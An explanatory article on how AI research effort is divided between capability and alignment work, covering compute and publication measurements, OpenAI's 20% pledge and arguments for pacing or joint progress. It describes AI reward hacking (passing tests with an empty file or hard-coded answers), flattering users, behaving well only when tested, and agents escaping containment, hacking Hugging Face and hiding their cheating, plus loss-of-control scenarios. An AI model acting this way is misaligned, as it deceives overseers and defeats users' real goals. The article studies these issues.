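# Capability work or alignment work: how AI research effort should be divided

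## What the two kinds of work are, and how effort is divided now

Artificial intelligence (AI) research divides roughly into capability work and alignment work. Capability work is research whose main effect is to increase the range or difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do. Alignment work aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Both draw on the same researchers, money and computers, so resources used for one are usually unavailable to the other. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the split for more than twenty years, and the heads of AI companies have recently joined them. Some want a large shift towards alignment, and some want to slow capability work outright. Others think the two advance best together, or see no reason to give alignment special priority.

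Alignment is part of safety research, which also includes monitoring AI systems while they run, making them robust to unusual or hostile inputs, and protecting them against misuse. Most published figures cover safety research as a whole, and each source defines it differently.

### A coding assistant as an example

Capability work includes research that makes AI models better at writing software, such as building larger models and giving them more practice on programming problems. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a standard test of this skill called SWE-bench. The test gives a model a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and the model must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Within two years, capability work took models from scores in the low single digits to nearly solving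 the whole benchmark.

Now suppose the project's test for the export button checks only that a file with the right name appears. An assistant could pass the test by writing an empty file with that name, even if it had the skill to repair the button. Getting it to make the repair, because that is what the programmer asked for, is alignment work.

The programmer wants an export that works, in code a colleague can still follow next year, and this is the true objective. The tests are a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that developers use to train or judge a system because they usually can't write down the true objective in full. Anthropic's essay describes good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Tests measure much of the first quality but very little of the second.

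People's output is hard to measure too. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, with Claude writing much of it. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity over quality. The company adds that it does not reward staff by the number of lines. Doing so would presumably make the count even less reliable.

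For many requests no test suite exists. A user may want the assistant to explain a bug clearly, and no program can check clarity. Developers then build the proxy out of human judgement, in three steps:

- The model produces several answers to the same request, and people say which one they prefer.
- Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score. In the usual formula, if two answers differ in score by $d$, the predicted chance that people prefer the higher one is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of two points predicts about 88%.
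- Developers adjust the original model, over many rounds, so that it produces answers to which the reward model gives high scores.

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The third step uses the reward model's score in place of judgments from the people who made the comparisons, so training also optimizes for any mistake the reward model has learned about their preferences.

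Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy objective in a way that defeats the true objective. The empty export file is an example, as is code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without computing anything. Under RLHF, raters might score a wrong explanation of the bug highly because it is fluent and confident. Reward hacking doesn't require the model to scheme, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score.

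Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems, commonly counted in hours of chip time. A frontier lab is a company developing the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. So a frontier lab's decision about how to divide its compute between capability and alignment work covers a minority of all AI computing, though it covers the part that produces the strongest models.

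### Where the dispute came from

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed one of the founding ideas of this debate, differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints the passage and comments on it line by line. Bostrom argued that probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that for the most dangerous technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biology, the proposal meant speeding up vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Applied to AI, it means having alignment methods ready before the systems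 that need them.

A 2002 paper by Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth hastening, because it could help people manage other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now. This shift fits a wider complaint in Nielsen's notes that informed people disagree, often with great confidence, about which technologies make people safer. A missile shield, for instance, defends a country but may also make it readier to strike first. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban can be useful without stopping everyone, just as house locks are useful even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

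The argument took a more practical form within computer science. In 2014 Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, wrote that the right response to the risks was to "change the goals of the field itself", from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values. Russell thought regulating basic research was infeasible and misdirected. He compared AI research to nuclear fusion research, where containing the reaction is an ordinary part of the work.

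In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for more research on making increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, many of them AI researchers. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a companion paper by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, set out what such research might contain. Its main headings for technical work were verification, validity, security and control. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and validity means showing that the specification was the right one. For the coding assistant, verification concerns whether its code passes the tests, and validity concerns whether the tests capture what the programmer wanted. The letter set no target for how much of the field's effort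 should go to such research, and for years afterwards there was little data on how much did.

### How much compute goes to safety

The most direct figure from inside a frontier lab dates from September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping all AI work. Days later, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives three sets of numbers about the company, including one on how it allocates compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the reason for choosing compute, which is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. An outsider can, at least in principle, check how many chips ran and for how long, but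 nobody can audit a researcher's attention that way.

Between 13 and 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company called this estimate conservative because it excludes work that improves both capability and safety. It also excludes the compute used to run safety classifiers, the automatic filters that check a model's traffic for dangerous use. The company added that safety research generally does not need as much compute as frontier training runs, so a share of compute is a poor measure of total effort.

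Those qualifications are fair, and they all come from the company that the figure describes. The figure covers one lab over eight days, so a single large training run starting or finishing in that window could have changed it noticeably. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic regards the measurements as prototypes, and that there is still no common method or independent checking for comparisons between labs. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with nearly the same access as its own risk teams.

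### How many papers concern safety

Published papers give a longer record. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With a language model's help, they sorted the papers by title and abstract and classed 1,178, about one in eight, as "safety and reliability". Because many papers have authors at several institutions, they also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By this measure, safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' output and 16% of the companies'.

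The companies come out ahead, but the category is broad. It includes technical and policy research on making models safer or more reliable, before or after release, so a paper on reducing factual errors in chatbots would qualify. Within the category, company research focuses heavily on alignment and pre-release testing, while universities do most of the work on bias. Strauss and colleagues were mainly worried about what happens once products reach the public. In a keyword search, only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

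Company papers are also an unrepresentative sample of the research companies do. The same study found signs of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding results for competitive reasons. If a lab starts withholding its capability findings more often than its safety findings, the safety share of its papers will rise even if its staff are doing the same work as before.

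Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a much narrower definition of safety and a much larger pool of 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. To count as safety, a paper had to deal with aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Ordinary reliability research went into a separate class. Silva argues that safety research ignores harm to Black communities and uses the counts to test that claim, but the counts are also one of the more careful measurements of the field's growth.

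Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Papers on AI ethics (discrimination, privacy, accountability and similar concerns) stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

Relative to the size of the venues, safety research is about as common at the three ethics conferences as at the seven technical ones. It made up 3.7% of the papers accepted at the ethics conferences and 3.1% at the technical conferences. The technical conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers, while the ethics conferences published only 63 in six years. Silva reads this as a sign that safety research barely enters the ethics venues, but those venues accept far fewer papers of any kind.

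The topics of safety research changed more than where it was published. In 2020, 56% of safety papers were on interpretability and understanding, the study of what goes on inside a model. By 2025 that share was 33%. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. This category covers red-teaming, where researchers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and alignment training, such as RLHF. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, dropped from 18% to under 1%. The 2020 percentages are unreliable because there were only 34 papers that year, so 18% is six papers. Interpretability grew from 19 papers to roughly 400 even as its share fell, while agent foundations stayed at a handful. Silva links the shift to the spread of chat models, which researchers could attack and train.

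Alignment in the strict sense is a modest part of the total. Over the six years, Silva classified 398 papers as alignment training and 113 as scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Together these are 23% of the safety papers and 0.7% of all papers. Much interpretability research is also meant to serve alignment, so the true share is higher. Silva counted 14 papers on scheming and deception, where a model hides its aims.

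Language models did most of the sorting, using only titles and abstracts. A second model agreed with the first on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as ethics or safety candidates, but agreement was 85% on whether ethics or safety was a central aim of the paper. Errors of that size would shift the level by a point or two but would not change the trend. A more serious limit is that the corpus excludes workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where frontier labs publish much of their safety work.

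### How many people work on it

Headcounts are rougher. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the field since 2022, estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. He added up the staff, organisation by organisation, of groups that describe their work as AI safety. He gives no matching count of capability researchers, so the estimates show that the field has grown but not what share of AI researchers work on safety. Spending is also hard to divide, because a frontier lab pays for both kinds of work out of one budget, and much of its research cost is compute, which Anthropic's 6% already describes.

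### Why the shares differ so much

| Source | What counts | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT之家, reporting Anthropic | Safety research, without mixed-purpose work | Anthropic's AI research and development compute, 13–20 July 2026 | about 6% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability, before and after release | Generative-AI papers from six universities, 2020 to March 2025 | 12% |
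| Strauss and colleagues | The same | Generative-AI papers from five companies, 2020 to March 2025 | 16% |
| Silva | Safety of highly capable systems | All main-track papers at ten conferences, 2020 | 0.5% |
| Silva | The same | The same conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |

The near-match between Anthropic's 6% and the conferences' 6.4% is an accident. The two figures share neither a definition nor a unit.

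Definitions alone can move a count several-fold. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap!* (2026), had already sorted papers from many of the same conferences, and they counted robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety. Silva checked 1,882 papers to which they had given the safety label. Only 27% landed in the narrower safety class. Another 31% went to reliability and 32% to general machine learning, often because the authors had used the word "safety" in some other sense. (In one branch of robotics and control, a "safe" learner is just a cautious one.)

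Work that serves both purposes is harder to classify. Suppose a researcher improves the reward model behind the coding assistant, so that it follows instructions more faithfully and therefore finishes more tasks. Under Silva's scheme, a conference paper on this work could count as alignment training, which is a safety category. Anthropic's method would leave the compute out of the safety total because the work also raised capability. Two proposals from November 2026, both written to make pacing enforceable, would go further and count it as capability work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, put everything with any positive effect on capability in that category. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much work as capability work rather than too little. They argue that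 wrongly excusing capability work does more damage to a pacing agreement than wrongly including harmless work. People also disagree about whether anyone can draw the line well.

The denominator matters as much. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of what a lab might disclose. Capability research takes 64% of its compute, research with minimal effect on capability 4%, classifiers that guard against misuse 4%, and serving customers 21%, including a small part that feeds back into training. The remaining 7% is idle. If only the research with minimal effect on capability counts as safety work, safety gets 4% of all the lab's compute but 6% of its research compute. If the classifiers are added to both the safety and research totals, the second share rises to 11%. All three figures are correct, so a lab could choose the one that made it look better or worse.

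The measured split also depends on the unit. Counting papers gives the same weight to one that took a graduate student a month on borrowed chips as to one that took a company a training run costing millions. Counting compute has the opposite bias, because it gives almost no weight to theory or to careful reading of a model's outputs, and enormous weight to training large models. If Anthropic is right that safety research needs less computing per project, a lab could assign a fifth of its researchers to safety and still report that safety gets 6% of its compute. A lab could also publish many safety papers while using nearly all its chips to develop the next model.

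## The case for moving effort to alignment now

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors, including Stuart Russell, asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton are pioneers of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. *Science* published the final version of the paper in May 2024.

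The third would also pay for work other than alignment, such as research on bias, tests for dangerous abilities and defences against misuse. The paper calls this sum "comparable" to what companies spend on AI capabilities, which can only be right if a good part of the remaining two-thirds goes to something other than capability work.

### The argument in five premises

The paper doesn't number its steps, but its case comes down to five premises:

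1. Alignment does not come free with capability. More compute and bigger models make AI more capable but leave many safety problems unsolved.
2. Alignment research takes time, and money spent later cannot buy that time back.
3. Alignment gets little effort, so the next researcher or chip-hour achieves more there than in capability work.
4. Failure may be irreversible, because people who lose control of autonomous AI systems may never regain it.
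5. The market underpays for alignment, because companies keep the profits from AI while others bear part of the harm.

If all five premises hold, companies and governments should start moving people, money and compute from capability work to alignment now. Some of the premises matter more to this conclusion than others.

### Whether capability brings alignment with it

Bengio and colleagues write that some kinds of robustness improve as models grow, while others stay the same or get worse. They also worry that a more capable system is better at exploiting weak points in the methods people use to check it, for instance by giving false but convincing answers. The coding assistant could show both effects, since a stronger model understands the programmer's request better but is also more likely to find out that the test checks only for a file name.

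The case for moving effort to alignment requires only that some important problems will stay unsolved unless people work on them directly. Good behaviour in current models is weak evidence against this premise. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research non-profit called Resolution, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 to expect a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If Irving is right, methods that work today could stop working just when failure would do the most harm.

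### Why the holders of this view say "now"

Some research has to happen in order. If an alignment method needs ten six-month rounds of experiments, each depending on the results of the last, the work takes five years, and a huge budget in the fifth year won't shorten it much. Training new researchers is also slow.

There is a case for waiting, though, because people who work on the alignment of future systems have to guess what those systems will look like and can guess wrong. In May 2024, after the two leaders of OpenAI's long-term alignment team resigned, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman set out the company's approach to safety. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), that approach put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. If the most informative experiments need models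 that don't exist yet, a year of research today is worth less than a year in 2030.

Bengio and colleagues answer that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early. That depends on how bad failure would be, which is why their claim that losing control of AI could be irreversible matters. They describe two ways it could happen. In one, an AI system with undesirable goals copies itself across servers around the world, as computer worms already do, and gains money and influence. In the other, companies, governments and militaries drop expensive human checks on AI decisions one by one, because rivals who have dropped them move faster.

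Even a small chance of a permanent loss can justify a lot of spending, because developers can't fix such a loss afterwards the way they fix most software faults. If every loss were recoverable, there would still be a case for more alignment work, since recoverable disasters are worth preventing too. But the case for urgency would be much weaker, because developers could learn from each failure and adjust their spending.

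### Why the market might underpay

Suppose a disaster would do harm worth $H$, and an alignment project that costs $c$ lowers its probability by $\Delta p$. The project benefits the world if $\Delta p \, H > c$, but a company that would bear only a fraction $s$ of the harm gains from it only if $s \, \Delta p \, H > c$.

If a disaster would cost 1 trillion dollars, a project that cuts its probability by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 1 billion dollars to the world. If the project costs 100 million dollars and the company would bear 5% of the harm, the company will turn it down, because the project is worth only 50 million dollars to the company. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so the fraction of the harm it bears, $s$, shrinks as the disaster gets larger. Bengio and colleagues want governments to hold developers legally liable for foreseeable harm, which would raise $s$,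 but only until the company's losses equal what it owns.

Alignment research also helps competitors once a company publishes it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to share results widely and to contribute to the safety of other companies' models. Sharing results is good for the world, but it gives any one company less reason to pay for the work.

Still, customers want an assistant that does what they ask, so developers have a commercial reason to do some alignment work. The premise that the market underfunds alignment holds best for work that guards against rare and very large failures, because customers may never notice such work. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI #16* and thinks OpenAI spends less on alignment than it should even on purely commercial grounds. If so, part of the shortfall is a business mistake that liability law alone wouldn't fix.

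This premise matters mainly as a reply to sceptics who trust the current split. If companies suffered all the harm from failure and judged that harm well, the small share of effort they give to safety would be some evidence that a small share is right.

### A small share does not prove a high return

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. That estimate is out of date, since Silva's count for ten conferences reached 6.4% in 2025. But even a 1% share would not show that additional effort does more good in alignment than in capability work, because a field can get little funding and still not benefit from more, as with perpetual-motion machines.

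The division of effort should depend on marginal return, the value that one more unit of effort adds. In a simple model with diminishing returns, effort $x$ in a field produces value $a \ln x$, where $a$ reflects how tractable the field is and how much its progress matters. One more unit then adds about $a/x$. If alignment has 6 units of effort and capability has 94, the next unit does more good in alignment as long as alignment's $a$ is more than about a sixteenth of capability's. That condition seems easy to meet. The best split in this model is proportional to $a$, so alignment should get a third of the effort if its $a$ is half of capability's.

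The model builds in its conclusion by assuming that the first units of effort in any field are the most productive, which isn't true of some fields. If a useful alignment experiment needs a training run at frontier scale, a budget too small for one such run may achieve very little, and increasing it slightly may add little more. Alignment's $a$ could also be close to zero if the problem is too hard for anyone to solve in time.

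The paper says that some of the challenges may need leaps of progress, and that it is unclear whether technical work can solve them in time. It concludes from the lack of past work only that more research "may" make progress. Neglect is therefore a reason to look for good opportunities in alignment, but the case for moving effort there needs separate evidence that those opportunities exist.

### What pulls researchers and firms towards capability

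A capability researcher can run a coding benchmark and see whether a change helped. Alignment researchers often lack such a score, because they distrust the proxies they can measure. This makes it easier for a capability team to show its managers progress and ask for more chips. Capability work also brings more prestige, because a record on a famous benchmark impresses customers, journalists and job candidates, while nobody sees the accidents that alignment methods prevent.

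In an interview, Hinton described an industry that focuses on short-term profits and immediate research results and rarely considers where AI is heading in the long run (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*).

Inside a frontier lab, the pay gap between alignment and capability researchers may be small, because both often hold shares in the company. Someone choosing between a lab and a university or non-profit probably faces a larger gap. Shares also give both groups a stake in the company's commercial success, and can make criticising it expensive. Some of the people who spoke to Kahn about OpenAI asked for anonymity because they feared losing their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to claw back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the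 paperwork.

Competition can pull whole firms away from safety. Dario Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). Under an earlier policy, Anthropic promised to stop training any model that reached a certain danger threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Semafor reports that the company has since dropped that promise, partly because executives saw no sense in binding themselves while rivals pressed ahead. This is the clearest example of the pull because Anthropic's leaders say they share the worries behind the original promise. They also say that no single company can slow down without regulation.

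### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for alignment on 5 July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and alignment head Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problem and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort.

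OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 people, in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its regular quarterly budget was far below that, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost influence as Altman returned. One said the problem had existed from the start.

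Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation puts the team's actual share of compute at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. There isn't much doubt that OpenAI gave the team far less compute than outsiders had expected, since the anonymous sources, the internal documents behind the *New Yorker* article and Leike's public account all support that conclusion.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of it at the end. Under the last reading, the company could have until July 2027 to meet it. The pledge also covered only compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute later grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total.

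OpenAI told a group of US senators in 2024 that its 20% compute commitment had always applied to safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described this work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. Counting ordinary product safety towards the 20% would contradict the announcement.

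OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that the company wanted to stop keeping them apart from everyone else, but also thinks critics have good grounds for doubting that safety will get enough priority. Alignment researchers may well learn more by working next to the people who build the models. But outsiders can't check what share of resources goes to a team without its own budget. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman.

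An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disputes that the company's alignment work has declined. In 2026 roon wrote that the alignment team still exists and is one of OpenAI's largest research programmes, and among those with the most compute. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI does a fair amount of alignment work, but thinks most of it is useful for current and near-future systems and offers no workable route to aligning superintelligence. Neither gives a figure, so roon's claim could be true whether the share is well above or well below the original 20%.

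### Promises and requests since 2025

Hinton has also asked for "like a third", but of companies' computing power. CBS News asked the AI labs how much of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number (*"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*). Anthropic has since published an estimate of 6% of its research compute, less than a fifth of the share Hinton wants.

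The policy that replaced Anthropic's promise to stop training commits the company to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in *TIME*. Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that catastrophic risk was significant. If every lab promised to match its rivals, they could all keep that promise while doing very little. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. It says the goals may change, but that it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't carry them out. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed an early draft of the policy and read it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk "are not keeping up with the pace of capabilities".

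In August 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training and said that new safety monitoring would add about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This compute is separate from the 2023 pledge and will be used to monitor AI systems while they run. Monitoring may catch a misaligned system without making the next one any better aligned.

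In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, LessWrong user ptd (2026) proposes that labs commit a fixed quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often takes 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. The threshold of 205 seems to come from comparing damage. If danger doubles every five points, a model at 205 is about 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169, and a cyberattack costing 3 to 6 billion dollars becomes something on the scale of Chernobyl. ptd calls the doubling rule heavily simplified and the 25% obviously too low, but defends the proposal as a precedent that companies might accept. Reactor safety spending is an odd guide to research budgets, since most of it buys equipment and procedures that engineers already understand.

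### Whether the field could use the money

A practical objection to all these targets is that money can't quickly produce good alignment research, because there are too few experienced people and too few problems on which anyone knows how to make progress. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 60 of them work on alignment. To raise that share to a third, it would have to add about 270 people to alignment, who would outnumber the experienced staff by more than four to one. Stephen McAleese's estimates imply that the number of full-time technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025. At that pace, alignment staff would take about seven years to grow from 6% to a third of a fixed research workforce.

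The usual reply on staffing is that capability researchers can switch to alignment. In a 2023 announcement, OpenAI called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and asked experts who had never worked on it to join. Switching is much faster than training people from scratch, but a good engineer may still need a year or two to learn which alignment problems are worth working on.

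The Superalignment team, one of the best-known alignment teams in the world, is evidence that some groups could have used more compute in 2023 and 2024. It had the people and the ideas, but according to one of Kahn's sources, a lack of compute held back its more ambitious projects. Money could have bought that compute. Most research teams want more chips, though, so we can't infer from this how much good the extra compute would have done.

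The objection that there are too few tractable problems is harder to answer. Irving's new organisation exists to pursue research bets that others neglect, so at least some experienced researchers think worthwhile bets remain. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments also use prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a solution that does not yet exist. Funders would pay mainly for results, so they would lose little if no one had a good idea.

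The objection is stronger against a sudden jump to a third than against a gradual rise that starts by moving compute. Labs also don't have to give safety research all the compute they take from capability research. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a lab that has sharply cut its capability research, the share of compute used for research with minimal effect on capability rises from 4% to 11%, while the share used to serve customers rises from about a fifth to about half.

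## The case for advancing capability and alignment together

Many people at frontier labs agree that alignment needs much more work, but think nobody can do that work well without the most capable models. On this view, taking people and chips away from capability work would also hurt alignment, because alignment researchers would have weaker models to study. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest statement of this position from a lab. It compares alignment to other sciences, where progress is slow when researchers lack close contact with what they study.

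### Failures that appear only in capable models

A model can't deceive its developers until it understands that it has developers, and it can't behave well just for a test until it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic therefore expects many of the most serious problems to arise only in systems near human level. If a weak coding assistant fails to repair the export button, researchers learn nothing about whether a stronger one would cheat on the test.

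Some alignment methods also work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Small models write poor criticisms and arguments, so researchers can learn little from them about whether either method works. Anthropic also argues that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will probably need large models to prove it.

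The best reply is that researchers can study a frontier model without building a stronger one. Anthropic itself did this with the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research before offering it to the public. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that a lab could stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if rivals didn't follow. Its alignment researchers could work on the lab's best model throughout the pause.

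Outsiders can do a good deal too. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that his group uses the leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. These models are some months behind the frontier. That delay hardly matters for studying how models recognise tests, but it matters a lot for checking whether the newest model has a trait no earlier model had. Such a check requires access to the lab that built the model, but it doesn't require another lab to build its own.

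It is also unclear when this argument stops applying. Anthropic wrote its essay in March 2023, when near-human-level systems were still some way off. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and people could still use the same reasoning to argue for building the next model. The argument justifies more capability work only if researchers are running out of things to learn from current models, or if the worst failures will appear only in stronger ones. Irving's expectation of a "phase shift" beyond human intelligence somewhat supports the second possibility, but in that case researchers would have to build the dangerous system to observe the failure.

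### Using capable models to supervise other models

Suppose the coding assistant writes 10,000 lines overnight. No programmer will read them all carefully, but a second model can, and it might pick out ten suspicious lines for the programmer to check, including the one that writes an empty export file. Anthropic believes that something like this is the only way to supervise very capable systems, because people can't supply enough accurate feedback on their own. It also expects larger models to understand human values better, since models learn about values from text as they learn any other subject. Labs hope that capable models will eventually do much of the alignment research.

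A better supervisor usually arrives together with a better system to supervise. If a lab upgrades both, the assistant gets better at hiding failures, such as an empty file, and we have no general reason to expect the reviewer to improve faster at finding them. If both are copies of one model, they may also share blind spots. And a system can understand human values well without acting on them, just as a competent fraudster can understand his victims well and still cheat them.

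This method is most convincing where checking is much easier than doing. Anyone can confirm that a line of code writes an empty file once somebody points to it. A five-year research plan is much harder to check, even when a model points out the weak parts.

### Finding faults through deployment

OpenAI's version of the view centres on iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger systems and learning from how people use each one. The company was more hesitant in 2019, when it initially withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse and released the model in stages over nine months. In February 2023, chief executive Sam Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that gradual releases give society time to adapt and give developers experience they can't get any other way.

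OpenAI revised the reasoning in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once imagined a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Preparing for such a moment would mean practicing on weak systems by treating them with more caution than they need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, so it thought the best way to prepare for the next system was to learn from experience with the current one.

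A month later, for example, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company's tests before release hadn't measured flattery, but users noticed it within days and OpenAI restored the older version.

Learning of this kind works only if somebody notices the failure, can still undo it, and has time to apply the lesson before the next model arrives. The flattery case easily met all three conditions. The incidents of 2026 were harder. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. People found out and the damage was limited, which is some evidence for the optimistic view, but agents that hide their cheating make the next failure harder to notice.

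Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks luck partly explains why Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That harm happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, before any question of releasing the agents to customers.

Even a long run of successful releases would be weak evidence of safety. Anthropic concedes that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If each of 20 releases carries an independent 1% chance of permanent disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. Experience reduces that risk only to the extent that later faults resemble earlier ones.

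The pace of releases also matters. If developers need six months to understand a fault and release a new model every two months, three more models will be out before they understand it. The argument for iterative deployment therefore favors small steps with time between them, which isn't how the labs have usually worked. OpenAI has moved a little in this direction. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests, and in November OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

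### Influencing rivals and law from the frontier

A lab with a leading model can show its rivals that a safety practice is commercially viable, and politicians are more likely to consult a company whose products matter. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) calls that strategy deeply flawed but grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

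Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in late summer 2026, gives a mixed account of the company in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents for transparency, publishing valuable alignment research and working with politicians on regulation. More recently, Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next frontier pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. A small non-profit with no frontier model could not have made these sacrifices.

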